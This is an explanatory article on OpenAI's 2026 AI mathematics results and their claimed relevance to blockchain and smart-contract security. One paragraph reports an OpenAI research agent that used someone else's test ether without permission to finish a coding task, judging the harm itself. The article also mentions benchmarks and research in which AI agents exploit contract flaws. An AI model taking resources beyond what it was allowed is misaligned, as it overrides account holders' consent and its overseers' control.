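# OpenAI's October 2026 study on AI-found mathematical solutions and smart contract security

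## Smart contracts, blockchain protocols and the mathematics behind them

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred new mathematical results produced by a model it had not made public, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Within a week, people who work on cryptocurrencies were arguing over whether such a model could also find flaws in the mathematics that protects blockchains, as Roberts reported in *A ‘Mathpocalypse’ is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (2026). The announcement did not mention blockchains or smart contracts, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of the results.

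A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers that follow the same rules, with no central operator. *Formal Specification, Verification, and Synthesis* (Tripakis, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, introduces the idea with a bank that stores its customers' balances on several machines so that one breakdown loses nothing. The machines must agree on every balance at all times, which computer scientists call the consensus problem. A bank can impose an answer when its machines disagree because it owns them, but a blockchain has no owner, so its computers have to reach agreement through a protocol, the set of rules by which they decide which transactions are valid and in what order. Bitcoin, which an unknown author writing as Satoshi Nakamoto described in 2008, was the first such system and was meant to be electronic cash that people could send without going through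 a financial institution.

In 2014 Vitalik Buterin proposed Ethereum, a blockchain that would run programs as well as record payments. A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain. It holds assets and moves them automatically according to its code. One of Buterin's examples is a treasury from which A can withdraw up to one daily limit and B up to another. Together they can withdraw any amount, and A can shut off B's access. Other contracts record balances in a currency, run an exchange or lend against collateral.

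OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which presented a test of AI agents on contract code, put the open-source crypto assets that smart contracts secure at more than $100 billion in February 2026. OpenAI gave no method for that figure and crypto prices swing widely, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The number of contracts is a poor guide to where the money is. Tripakis cites a count of over 80 million on Ethereum, but also an analysis in which 70% of the contracts from one year had never received a call, and an estimate that about 70% of the live ones are copies of 15 templates. Tripakis advises caution with all such numbers. The copying matters for security because every exact copy of a template shares its flaws.

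### One payment from start to finish

Suppose Alice wants to pay Bob in a token, a currency whose balances are recorded by a smart contract on Ethereum. The contract stores a table with one balance for each account and has a function named "transfer", which takes a recipient and an amount. Alice's wallet, the program that manages her keys, creates a transaction addressed to the token contract, not to Bob. Bob's address appears only in the data field, as an input to the function. *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, shows that the data field of a real payment of this kind contains four bytes that identify the transfer function, then the recipient's address, then the amount, which was 990,206,452 of the token's smallest units. The transaction also includes a sequence number, which prevents anyone from submitting the same payment twice, and an upper limit on the fee.

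The wallet then signs the transaction with a digital signature, a number that proves who authorised it. Only Alice has the private key used to make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The wallet computes the signature from the contents of the transaction, so the check fails if someone alters the amount or the recipient on the way.

Next the wallet broadcasts the transaction, which joins a pool of others waiting for a validator. Validators are computers that gather transactions into blocks and vote on those blocks, and each is backed by a deposit of ether, Ethereum's currency. They reject the transaction if its signature or running number is wrong.

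If both are right, the contract's code runs and compares the amount with Alice's balance. If she has enough, it subtracts the amount from her entry in the table and adds it to Bob's. If she has too little, the code stops and the network discards any changes the call had made, but Alice still pays for the computation. She pays per unit of gas, a measure of computing work. A plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 units, which costs 0.0042 ether at a price of 200 billionths of an ether per unit. A call to a contract usually takes more gas.

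The other validators run the same code on the same inputs and must produce the same table. The new balances are now in a block, but the block is not yet final. Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction*, part of a course for contract developers, puts the usual wait at two periods of about 6.4 minutes each. By then, at least two-thirds of all active validators have attested to the block by signing a vote for it. After that, according to *Transactions*, only an attack on the whole network, costing many billions of dollars, could change the record.

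The network checked a signature and ran a program, but it never checked whether Alice meant to pay Bob. If a thief had held her key, or the program had contained a mistake, every step would have gone through in the same way.

### Why a mistake costs more than in a bank

Banks also suffer software errors and theft. Roberts says an AI-powered hacker would threaten banks and blockchains alike, but most banks could reverse the transactions, whereas blockchain transactions are generally irreversible. *Trillion dollar security*, a survey of Ethereum's security problems, treats this irreversibility as both a strength and a weakness, because everyone can rely on the record but one stolen key or rushed approval can cause a permanent loss.

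Attackers can also take their time studying the target. Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how well AI agents exploit contracts, in a project of two research fellowships, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program. They describe the source code and transaction logic of blockchain applications as public, with no human in the loop when money moves. In their own data, though, about 23,500 of some 39,000 recently traded tokens on one blockchain had verified source code on the public explorer site. For the others, a reader has only the compiled instructions, which are also public but much harder to read.

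Deployed code on Ethereum usually cannot change, as the developer guide *Smart contract security* explains, so a developer who learns of a flaw may be unable to fix it in place. One workaround is to split the application into a "proxy" contract that holds the balances and forwards every call, and a second contract that holds the logic. To upgrade, the developer deploys a new logic contract and points the proxy at it. Another workaround is an emergency stop, which blocks the vulnerable functions. However, an upgrade often needs the approval of several parties, which gives an attacker time, and whoever controls the emergency stop has power over other people's money. Users then have to trust that person, which is the kind of trust Nakamoto set out to avoid.

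Flaws in smart contracts have caused large losses on Ethereum. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. In 2017 thieves took about $30 million from wallets built on a contract by the company Parity. Later that year a second Parity flaw locked up more than $300 million in ether. That ether is still recorded on the blockchain, but no one can move it.

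The DAO is the famous exception to irreversibility. In July 2016 most of Ethereum's community adopted a protocol change that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. A community can therefore undo the effects of past transactions if enough of its members agree, but in this case that took weeks of argument and split the network, so it is not a routine remedy.

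### Where the mathematics sits

Alice's payment depended on mathematics in three places: the cryptography that checked her signature, the protocol that made the record final, and the arithmetic inside the token's contract. What people have proved about each differs greatly.

Cryptography supplies the building blocks, mainly signatures and hash functions. A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data gives an unrelated number. Blockchains use hashes to label transactions and to tie each block to the one before it. This is safe only if nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, so the protection depends entirely on how much computation it takes to find one.

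The four bytes that identified the transfer function are the beginning of a hash of the function's name and input types. Four bytes allow only 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, and *Transactions* notes that several known functions share the same four. This is harmless because the bytes only need to distinguish the functions within one contract. Ethereum's full hashes have 32 bytes, so finding two inputs with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than all the world's computers could make.

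Nobody has proved that no method is quicker than trial and error. Cryptographers call this a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a certain computation is infeasible, on which a cryptographic system relies. Signatures also need one, that nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. This includes the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, the signature scheme at the centre of the October debate. The reason to trust it is that very able people have looked for a shortcut for decades and have not published one. That is decent evidence, but it comes from human searches, so it is weaker now that AI can search too.

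Problems believed to be hard sometimes turn out not to be. Later in October, OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026). The hypothesis was that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, so the work doubles each time the problem grows by a few variables. Wallet signatures depend on a different assumption.

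With the protocol, theorists can often do better than assume. Take the rule that a block becomes final once two-thirds of validators have attested to it, and suppose there are 900 validators with equal votes. A final block needs 600 of them. If two conflicting blocks both became final, they would have 1,200 votes between them, from 900 voters, so at least 300 validators must have voted for both. The protocol forbids that. It follows that as long as fewer than a third of the validators break the rules, the network cannot finalise two rival versions of Alice's balance. (Ethereum weighs votes by the size of the deposit, which changes nothing in the argument.)

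This short mathematical proof assumes that nobody can forge the digital signatures used as votes. If the signature scheme were broken, the protocol's guarantee would fail. The proof covers the protocol's rules but not the software that validators run. It also doesn't guarantee that the network will finalise anything. If 301 of the 900 validators go offline, no block can collect 600 votes.

The third place is the code of each contract. The central idea is the invariant, a condition that must stay true whatever a program does. For Alice's token, the balances must always add up to the total supply. A transfer doesn't change this sum. If Alice has x, Bob has y and she sends him a, their combined balance afterwards is (x − a) + (y + a), which equals x + y.

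Numbers in a smart contract have a fixed size, unlike those in school algebra. A result that is too large wraps around, which *Smart contract security* compares to a car's odometer going back to zero after its highest reading. An eight-bit number can be at most 255, so adding 10 to 250 gives 4 unless there is a safeguard. Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, has guarded against this since version 0.8.0, but code from older versions needs its own checks.

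Rounding is a subtler problem. Ethereum contracts work in whole units, so if three people are each owed a third of 10 units, the contract has to round. If it rounds down, it pays out 9 units and keeps 1, but if it rounds up, it owes 12 units and has only 10. These differences are small, but in November 2025 an attacker exploited the direction of rounding in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, to take more than $120 million of other users' money, according to Xiao and colleagues.

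Some invariants are more specific to an application than a simple sum. Certora (2022), a company that sells verification tools, gives the example of Trident, a trading pool where users deposit funds and receive shares. The pool's funds and shares must both be zero or both be above zero. Otherwise, the shares are worth nothing or no one can claim the funds. Certora's software found a way to violate this condition before the contract went live, and the developers fixed the bug.

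A case like that is a counterexample, a single case that shows a general statement to be false. For example, it is false that sending *a* tokens always lowers the sender's balance by *a*, because Alice's balance stays the same if she sends the tokens to herself. Mathematicians use counterexamples to disprove conjectures, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 of them among OpenAI's 372 October results. In a contract, an input that breaks an invariant reveals a bug, which may allow theft if somebody can profit from it.

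### Audits and proofs

Careful developers look for such cases themselves before they deploy a contract. They usually start with tests, running the code on sample inputs and checking whether the results are right. Tests can reveal bugs but can't rule them out, since they cover only the inputs someone thought of. If a function fails only when its input is above 5 and below 10, a tester who tries 1, 5, 10 and 100 will find nothing wrong with it.

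An audit adds outside reviewers, who check the code for faults. Cardano's *Smart Contract Security*, a guide for developers on another blockchain, likens this to penetration testing, where a company hires people to try to break into its systems before criminals do. *Smart contract security* warns that audits will not catch every bug. Many projects therefore also pay bounties to outsiders who report flaws. One such report revealed a bug in Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. The hacker who reported it received a large reward. A clean audit means that competent reviewers found no further faults, and its value depends on who they were and how long they had.

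A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a program or theorem is supposed to establish. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. The Ethereum page *Formal verification of smart contracts* sets out a common form of specification, {P} c {Q}, which means that if condition P is true before the program c runs, and c finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For a transfer of n tokens from Alice to Bob, P would be that Alice has at least n tokens, and Q would be that her balance has gone down by n, Bob's has gone up by n and every other balance is unchanged. This form doesn't rule out a program that never finishes, but on Ethereum such a program would run out of gas and the network would cancel its changes.

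Verification tools treat the amount a user withdraws as an unknown, rather than testing a specific amount such as 5 ether. For the function that fails between 5 and 10, one kind of tool would give a solver the condition "x is above 5 and x is below 10", and the solver might return 7. If the tool can show that no value satisfies the condition for failure, it has proved that the failure cannot occur for any input. People can also write the proof themselves in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step.

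A proof is much stronger than an auditor's opinion, but it covers only the properties in the specification. An auditor may notice that a function should not be public even if the specification doesn't say so. If the specification requires that balances always add up but not that users can withdraw, a contract can pass and still lock everyone's money away. *Formal verification of smart contracts* cites the Parity wallet incident as a failure of this second kind of property.

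Bräm, Eilers and colleagues, computer scientists who work on verifying contracts, point out that a contract also frequently interacts with outside code that nobody has verified and that may be hostile, so a proof can rely on far fewer assumptions. In the DAO theft, the attacker's contract called back into the fund's contract during a withdrawal, before the fund had reduced the balance. A proof that assumed each withdrawal ran from start to finish without interruption would have missed this attack.

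## What OpenAI published in October 2026

News sites in 2026 credited OpenAI with finding that AI can reach unexpected mathematical solutions and that these may matter for the security of blockchain protocols and smart contracts. OpenAI has published plenty of evidence for the first claim. The second seems to come from the news sites themselves, since no known OpenAI text from October 2026 connects the company's mathematics to smart contracts or blockchains.

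### Where the smart contract claim came from

The closest match for the wording is from May 20, when Miller (2026), in *OpenAI's Breakthrough in Discrete Geometry and Its Implications for Cryptocurrency*, reported that OpenAI's AI had disproved a major conjecture about points on a plane. Miller wrote that this had "implications for cryptocurrency and smart contracts". Crypto Briefing, a cryptocurrency news site, linked the same disproof to contract verification.

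In October, some of the world's leading cryptographers were alarmed at how fast AI was advancing in mathematics, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Roberts described similar fears in finance. The concern was about encryption and digital signatures, not mistakes in contract code, and the warnings came from outside OpenAI. Anyone who dates the smart contract claim to October has probably confused it with these warnings.

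OpenAI has written about smart contract security in another context, when it presented EVMbench in February with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. EVMbench tests how well AI agents detect, patch and exploit serious flaws. These are programming tasks, and agents can do well on them without proving anything new.

A further source of confusion is an incident in June, when an OpenAI research model used test currency from somebody else's wallet, without permission, to finish a coding task. Schenck (2026) described it on October 16 in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*. Slashdot's *An OpenAI Research Agent 'Stole' Test Ethereum to Finish a Coding Task* (2026) quoted OpenAI's conclusion that a model can act on its own judgment of the likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. The incident therefore concerns the model's conduct and not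 its mathematics.

### The disproof in May

The conjecture in Miller's article best illustrates what "unexpected" means here. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs, among n points on a flat sheet, can be exactly one unit apart.

A square grid is a good start. If 10,000 points form a 100 by 100 grid and the unit is the gap between neighbours, 19,800 pairs are at unit distance, and a point inside the grid has four partners. If the unit is five gaps instead, the total rises to 56,248 pairs. A point well inside the grid then has 12 partners. Four are five steps away along an axis, and the other eight are three steps along one axis and four along the other, which is also a distance of five because 3² + 4² = 5².

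In general, a point has one partner for each way of reaching the chosen distance in whole steps, so a distance gives many partners if its square is a sum of two squares in many ways. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives 16 partners once all the directions are counted. It is also 5 × 13, a product of two primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Every new prime of this kind in the product doubles the number of partners. But the primes get larger, so the distance gets longer and the grid has to grow to fit it. With the best choice of distance, n points give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, but extremely slowly, the exponent falls slowly towards 1.

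Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better than this. More precisely, for every ε > 0, any n points have at most n^(1 + ε) pairs at unit distance once n is large enough. Most mathematicians believed this for nearly eighty years, though the best upper bound they could prove was much weaker, about n^(4/3).

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It constructed an infinite family of point sets in which the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n^(1 + δ), for a fixed δ above zero. The model replaced the whole-number grid with richer number systems from algebraic number theory, in which many more of the differences between points have length one. The result surprised people because they had expected the conjecture to be proved, and because the tools came from a distant part of mathematics. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist who saw the result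 early, called it a milestone in AI mathematics.

The gain appears only for enormous sets. If the exponent were 1.01, 10^100 points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, would have 10^101 pairs at unit distance, or 20 partners per point on average. An ordinary grid in which the unit distance is √325 times the spacing already gives 24. The old construction can therefore be better at any size that could matter in practice. The May result disproved a belief about how fast the number of pairs grows as the set gets larger.

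It's hard to see how this would help anybody check a token contract, which contains no such arrangement of points. The link that Crypto Briefing and Miller drew makes more sense as an analogy. A model that finds a counterexample where experts expected a proof might also find an input that breaks an invariant auditors expected to hold. This is a reasonable guess about general ability, but only tests on contract code can confirm it. OpenAI's own assessment was about research. The company wrote in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that the disproof had already inspired further developments in those two fields.

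### Ten results in August

The August publication presented ten results, each of which settled or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. They came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quoted the company's estimate that generating the text needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, another OpenAI model. That is about $200 per problem. The estimate covers the computation that found the solutions, not the later work people did with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

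OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists six fields in which it had produced results: high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. Coding theory studies how to add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and cryptographers developed it largely because they expect it to withstand quantum computers.

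The August results were closer in subject to blockchain security than the May disproof was. They still did not bear directly on Alice's payment, because her wallet's signature depends on elliptic curves, not lattices.

### The release of October 6

The October release was much larger. OpenAI put 722 manuscripts into a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share files, along with rules for revising and citing them. It had taken advice from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", words that Constantin (2026) put at the top of *OpenAI maths release*.

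OpenAI identified the model behind the results only as an internal frontier model and said it was working to release it responsibly. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). A group usually covers one problem or a few related ones.

The Unique Games Conjecture shows why there are more manuscripts than problems. In a Unique Games puzzle, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. It is easy to tell whether all the constraints can be satisfied at once. The conjecture was that it is very hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all of them can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which no more than a few can.

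The main manuscript in that group proves this by giving, for any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, an efficient method of turning a 3-SAT problem into a Unique Games puzzle. If the 3-SAT problem has a solution, some assignment satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the puzzle's constraints. If it has none, no assignment satisfies more than a share δ. Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Companion manuscripts prove related results directly. One concerns the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every link touches a chosen point. A simple method always finds a choice at most twice as large as necessary, and the manuscript proves that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT.

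According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) as fully solved and reported partial solutions, covering special cases, for another 27% (about 100). The model made some other kind of progress on the remaining 37 or so. It tried 4,000 problems in total, so it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The two sets of problems may have differed a lot in difficulty, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model is weaker.

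Percentages say little about how important the problems were. The apparent proofs include 90 of the 500 top open problems in mathematics on one list, but AI systems compiled that ranking. Leech and colleagues put at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in the subject. Two of their examples come from number theory:

- The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and until then nobody had excluded them from a strip of any fixed width.
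- No algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the same for solutions in whole numbers since 1970. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the release, so a mistake in either would undermine it.

Most of the release consists of general proofs. The 78 counterexamples make up 21% of the results, and some of them resemble the May disproof. Karol Borsuk asked in 1933 whether any bounded shape in d dimensions can be cut into d + 1 pieces that are all smaller across than the original. Mathematicians had known since 1993 that the answer is no in some very high dimensions, and by 2014 they had lowered the smallest known such dimension to 64. The October manuscript lowers it to nine. Another manuscript returns to unit distances and proves that five colours are not enough to colour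 the plane if points one unit apart must differ in colour.

### How little each result cost

Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt given to a single AI agent, which then worked without further guidance. OpenAI said that the theorem on the zeta function, whose manuscript runs to 199 pages, did not come from this standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computation.

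Each result used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription service for individuals. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result, so OpenAI can't have used the teams of 10,000 agents it had used before. At that rate, the 372 successes would have cost between about $37,000 and $372,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the whole run of 4,000 problems would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. These totals are guesses based on another guess, but even the highest is small compared with the cost of employing mathematicians to work on 4,000 open problems.

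For security, the price of an attempt matters more than any single theorem, because the evidence for hardness assumptions is that past attempts to break them failed. Only OpenAI controlled this model in October. If one attempt costs a few hundred dollars, whoever controls such a model can make thousands of attempts on questions that only a few specialists used to work on each decade.

OpenAI also held back most of the evidence about how the model had worked. It released prompts for only ten proofs, along with accounts of the model's attempts at them. The repository labels these accounts "reasoning traces", although Leech and colleagues object that they are compressed summaries, and the announcement itself calls them summaries. For the failures, OpenAI promised statistics about the number of problems attempted. Cryptographers couldn't learn from those whether the model had tried and failed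 to break a particular assumption, which would have been useful to know.

OpenAI withdrew three of the repository's manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The repository's introduction included a warning that results without a computer-checked version "could have issues".

### How close the results came to cryptography

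The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is the best public guide to the parts of the release nearest to computing. It contains 188 manuscripts from 103 of the release's 372 groups, covering theoretical computer science, combinatorics, logic, quantum computing and a few neighbouring fields. It has no heading for cryptography, coding theory or consensus protocols, but several of its results touch on those subjects, and the 269 groups left out may also include work on them.

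The result closest to working cryptography is probably a theorem about shuffling cards. In a Thorp shuffle, the dealer cuts the deck into equal halves, takes one card from each half at a time and tosses a coin to decide which of the two goes down first. The theorem shows that the number of shuffles needed to mix the deck grows only with the logarithm of the number of cards, which is the slowest growth possible. Cryptographers have used this shuffle to design ciphers for short pieces of data such as credit card numbers, with a secret key in place of the coin. Fast mixing is good for a cipher, so the result doesn't help an attacker.

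OpenAI also published a faster algorithm for Subset Sum, which does not threaten Ethereum's wallet signatures because they do not depend on Subset Sum. The problem is to pick some of n given numbers so that they add up to a target, and cryptographers in the 1970s built encryption schemes on it. Since 1974 the standard method has taken about 2^(n/2) steps in the worst case. The new algorithm takes about 2^(0.49n), an important theoretical advance because nobody had beaten the exponent of one half in fifty years. With 256 numbers, it reduces 2^128 steps to about 2^125.4, a factor of six, and the computation remains completely out of reach.

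Other manuscripts give faster algorithms for arithmetic that cryptographic software uses, such as multiplying large integers, or remove the need for random choices when factoring polynomials, a step in decoding some error-correcting codes. The practical effect is tiny. Aaronson gives the running time of the new Fourier transform algorithm as n log^0.9999999999999 n and doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. For an input of a trillion numbers, it would save less than one part in a trillion compared with n log n, even if it had no extra overheads. For factoring polynomials, the existing methods that use random choices are already fast.

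A quantum result in the selection concerns exact factoring with a fixed set of basic operations. It has been public knowledge since 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers and break elliptic-curve signatures by a related method. These systems are protected for now because nobody is known to have a large enough quantum computer, and a more exact algorithm does not change that.

Some of the papers have hardly any connection to blockchains, though their titles suggest one. One of the two new results behind the theorem on equations in fractions is about elliptic curves, which wallet signatures also use. However, the manuscript deals with curves over the rational numbers, where a single curve can have infinitely many points. Signature schemes use curves over a finite set of numbers, where the hard problem is different. The "k-server problem", also in the selection, is about moving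 a few servers to meet requests while keeping the total distance they travel as short as possible. It has no bearing on how a blockchain's computers reach agreement.

Two sets of results in the October release are distantly related to contract verification, the subject that Crypto Briefing raised in May. One group of manuscripts gives quasipolynomial algorithms for parity games, and for two harder kinds of game. Software that checks or designs programs meant to run forever sometimes has to solve parity games. A quasipolynomial algorithm's running time grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size but far more slowly than an exponential. Researchers had already found such an algorithm for parity games in 2017, so the advance is in the other two kinds. A separate manuscript is about type systems, the logical rules on which proof languages such as Lean are based. It proves, for a broad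 class of them, that if every expression can be simplified in at least one way that ends, then every way of simplifying any expression ends. Both results are of interest to people who study verification, but they would make no noticeable difference to a developer checking a token contract.

Aaronson thinks it would be a mistake to judge the release by this. He argues that if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas in all 372 groups, they would find all sorts of new uses for them, some practical. That is plausible, since number theory had few applications before cryptographers used it. But his forecast is about ideas that people have yet to absorb, and it isn't specific to blockchains.

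*OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) describes three more results that OpenAI published on October 26, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and work on the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. The link between AI's mathematics and security became more concrete on December 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public.

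Before the December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say whether the model behind the October release had found any of them. But a company that handles such discoveries this way would probably not post one on GitHub among several hundred theorems, so the absence of a cryptographic attack from the October release is poor evidence that OpenAI's models had not found one.

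## How a mathematical result becomes a security weakness

A new theorem doesn't put anyone's money at risk by itself, even if it is about cryptography. For an attacker to use it against a working system, five conditions have to hold:

- The result concerns something that a deployed system relies on. A flaw in a signature scheme matters to a blockchain only if its wallets, validators or contracts use that scheme.
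- It holds at the sizes in use. A shortcut that works only for hashes of a billion bytes would not affect Ethereum's 32-byte hashes.
- It gives a procedure or a specific input, and not only a proof that one exists. Inputs that share an Ethereum hash do no harm as long as nobody can name them.
- The procedure is affordable. Someone has to pay for the computing time, and a thief will rarely spend more than the target is worth.
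- The system exposes the weak point. The attacker must be able to submit the harmful input, or obtain whatever data the procedure needs.

These conditions come from reasoning about what an attacker would have to do, not from an official standard. Some unmet conditions are also more likely to stay unmet than others. If no system uses a scheme, an attack on it will stay harmless until somebody deploys the scheme. But if an attack is harmless only because it is too slow, other researchers may speed it up, and the system's users can't prevent that.

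### A transfer to oneself

A bug in a contract can meet all five conditions with very little mathematics. Take a toy token with three accounts that hold 50, 30 and 20 units, so the total supply is 100. Its transfer routine has four steps:

1. Read the sender's balance and the recipient's balance.
2. Stop if the sender has less than the amount.
3. Write the sender's old balance, minus the amount, in the sender's entry.
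4. Write the recipient's old balance, plus the amount, in the recipient's entry.

If the first account sends 10 to the second, the routine reads 50 and 30, then writes 40 and 40. The total is still 100. If the first account instead sends 10 to itself, the routine reads the same entry twice and gets 50 both times. It writes 40 in that entry, then overwrites it with 60. The three balances are now 60, 30 and 20, which add up to 110, although nobody has paid in anything.

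Every line of the routine looks right, but its author had not considered a transfer from an account to itself. The algebra behind an ordinary transfer, (x − a) + (y + a) = x + y, assumes that x and y are the balances in two separate entries. When there is only one entry, the second write overwrites the first and the balance becomes x + a.

Random tests would probably miss the bug, because with a million accounts, a randomly chosen sender and recipient will be the same account only about once in a million tries. A reviewer who considers that case will find the bug in a minute. The fix is just as quick. The routine should read the recipient's balance only after it has written the sender's. If an account holding 50 sent 10 to itself, the routine would then read 50, write 40, read 40 and write 50.

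This bug would be a real weakness in a deployed token. The token relies on a fixed total, and the bug works for any amount the sender has. Because the exact input is known and any holder can call the transfer function, a holder could try it for one transaction fee. A small change could remove the danger. If only the contract's owner could call the routine, outsiders couldn't reach the bug. And if a verification tool reported only that it had failed to prove the total constant, an attacker would still have to find the input.

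Anyone can also easily confirm a bug like this by running the routine and adding up the balances. The cryptographer Matthew Green makes the same point about attacks on cryptography on the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026). AI models are good at producing real results but better at producing convincing false ones, so experts can spend a long time checking a claim. If an attack runs in a few hours, they can check it by running it.

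In both the toy example and the unit-distance disproof in May, people had assumed that no exception existed. Finding the exception in May required advanced number theory, but finding the one in the toy example only requires considering that two names might refer to one account. A model could therefore be very good at finding contract bugs without being able to prove new theorems.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

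OpenAI's best-known October result about computation does not hold at the problem sizes used in practice. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains up to three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one must be met. With n variables, there are 2^n assignments to try.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that their proposal is false, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

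The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring less important factors, it is 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), where the O stands for an unspecified constant multiple. The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any positive constant c, the algorithm therefore takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough, so the hypothesis fails.

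An algorithm can refute the hypothesis and still be faster than 2^n steps only for enormous inputs. Suppose a hypothetical algorithm takes 2^(100n/log2 n) steps, where log2 n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. This would refute the hypothesis because 100/log2 n shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the algorithm takes fewer than 2^n steps only when log2 n exceeds 100, which requires more than 2^100 variables, or about 10^30.

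| Variables (n) | log2 n | Steps to try every assignment | Steps for the made-up algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 2^1,024 | 2^10,240 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 2^1,048,576 | 2^5,242,880 |
| 2^100 | 100 | 2^n | 2^n |
| 2^200 | 200 | 2^n | 2^(n/2) |

For a problem with about a million variables, the made-up "faster" algorithm's running time has an exponent five times as large as that of trying every assignment, which is itself a slow method. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gives the best guaranteed running time before October as about 1.307^n, or roughly 2^(0.386n). The made-up algorithm would beat that only on problems with more than about 10^78 variables.

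OpenAI's actual algorithm becomes useful only on even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (ETH is the exponential time hypothesis), Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm simply searches through all the possibilities until the number of variables and clauses reaches 2^131071. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. The algorithm therefore offers no improvement over a plain search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

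Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another in late November. Simpler versions of an algorithm are often the first step towards practical ones, but in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of this one will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that records the cause of each dead end so as to avoid similar ones. His prediction is unproven, but Szeider's number makes it easy to believe. Many contract verification tools use solvers that work by this method, so the refutation doesn't speed up the defenders' work either.

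Even a 3-SAT algorithm that was fast at ordinary sizes might not help to break a code. An attacker can turn the search for a secret key into a 3-SAT problem, because checking a guessed key is a computation and clauses can describe any computation. But the clauses need variables for the intermediate steps of the check as well as for the key. Suppose a key has 128 bits and checking a guess involves a million intermediate values. Trying every key takes 2^128 guesses. A 3-SAT algorithm that needed only 2^(n/1000) steps for n variables would greatly improve on the old record, but with a million variables it would take 2^1000 steps. Fortnow gives a similar reason why OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for Subset Sum or for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. He says that translating either into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

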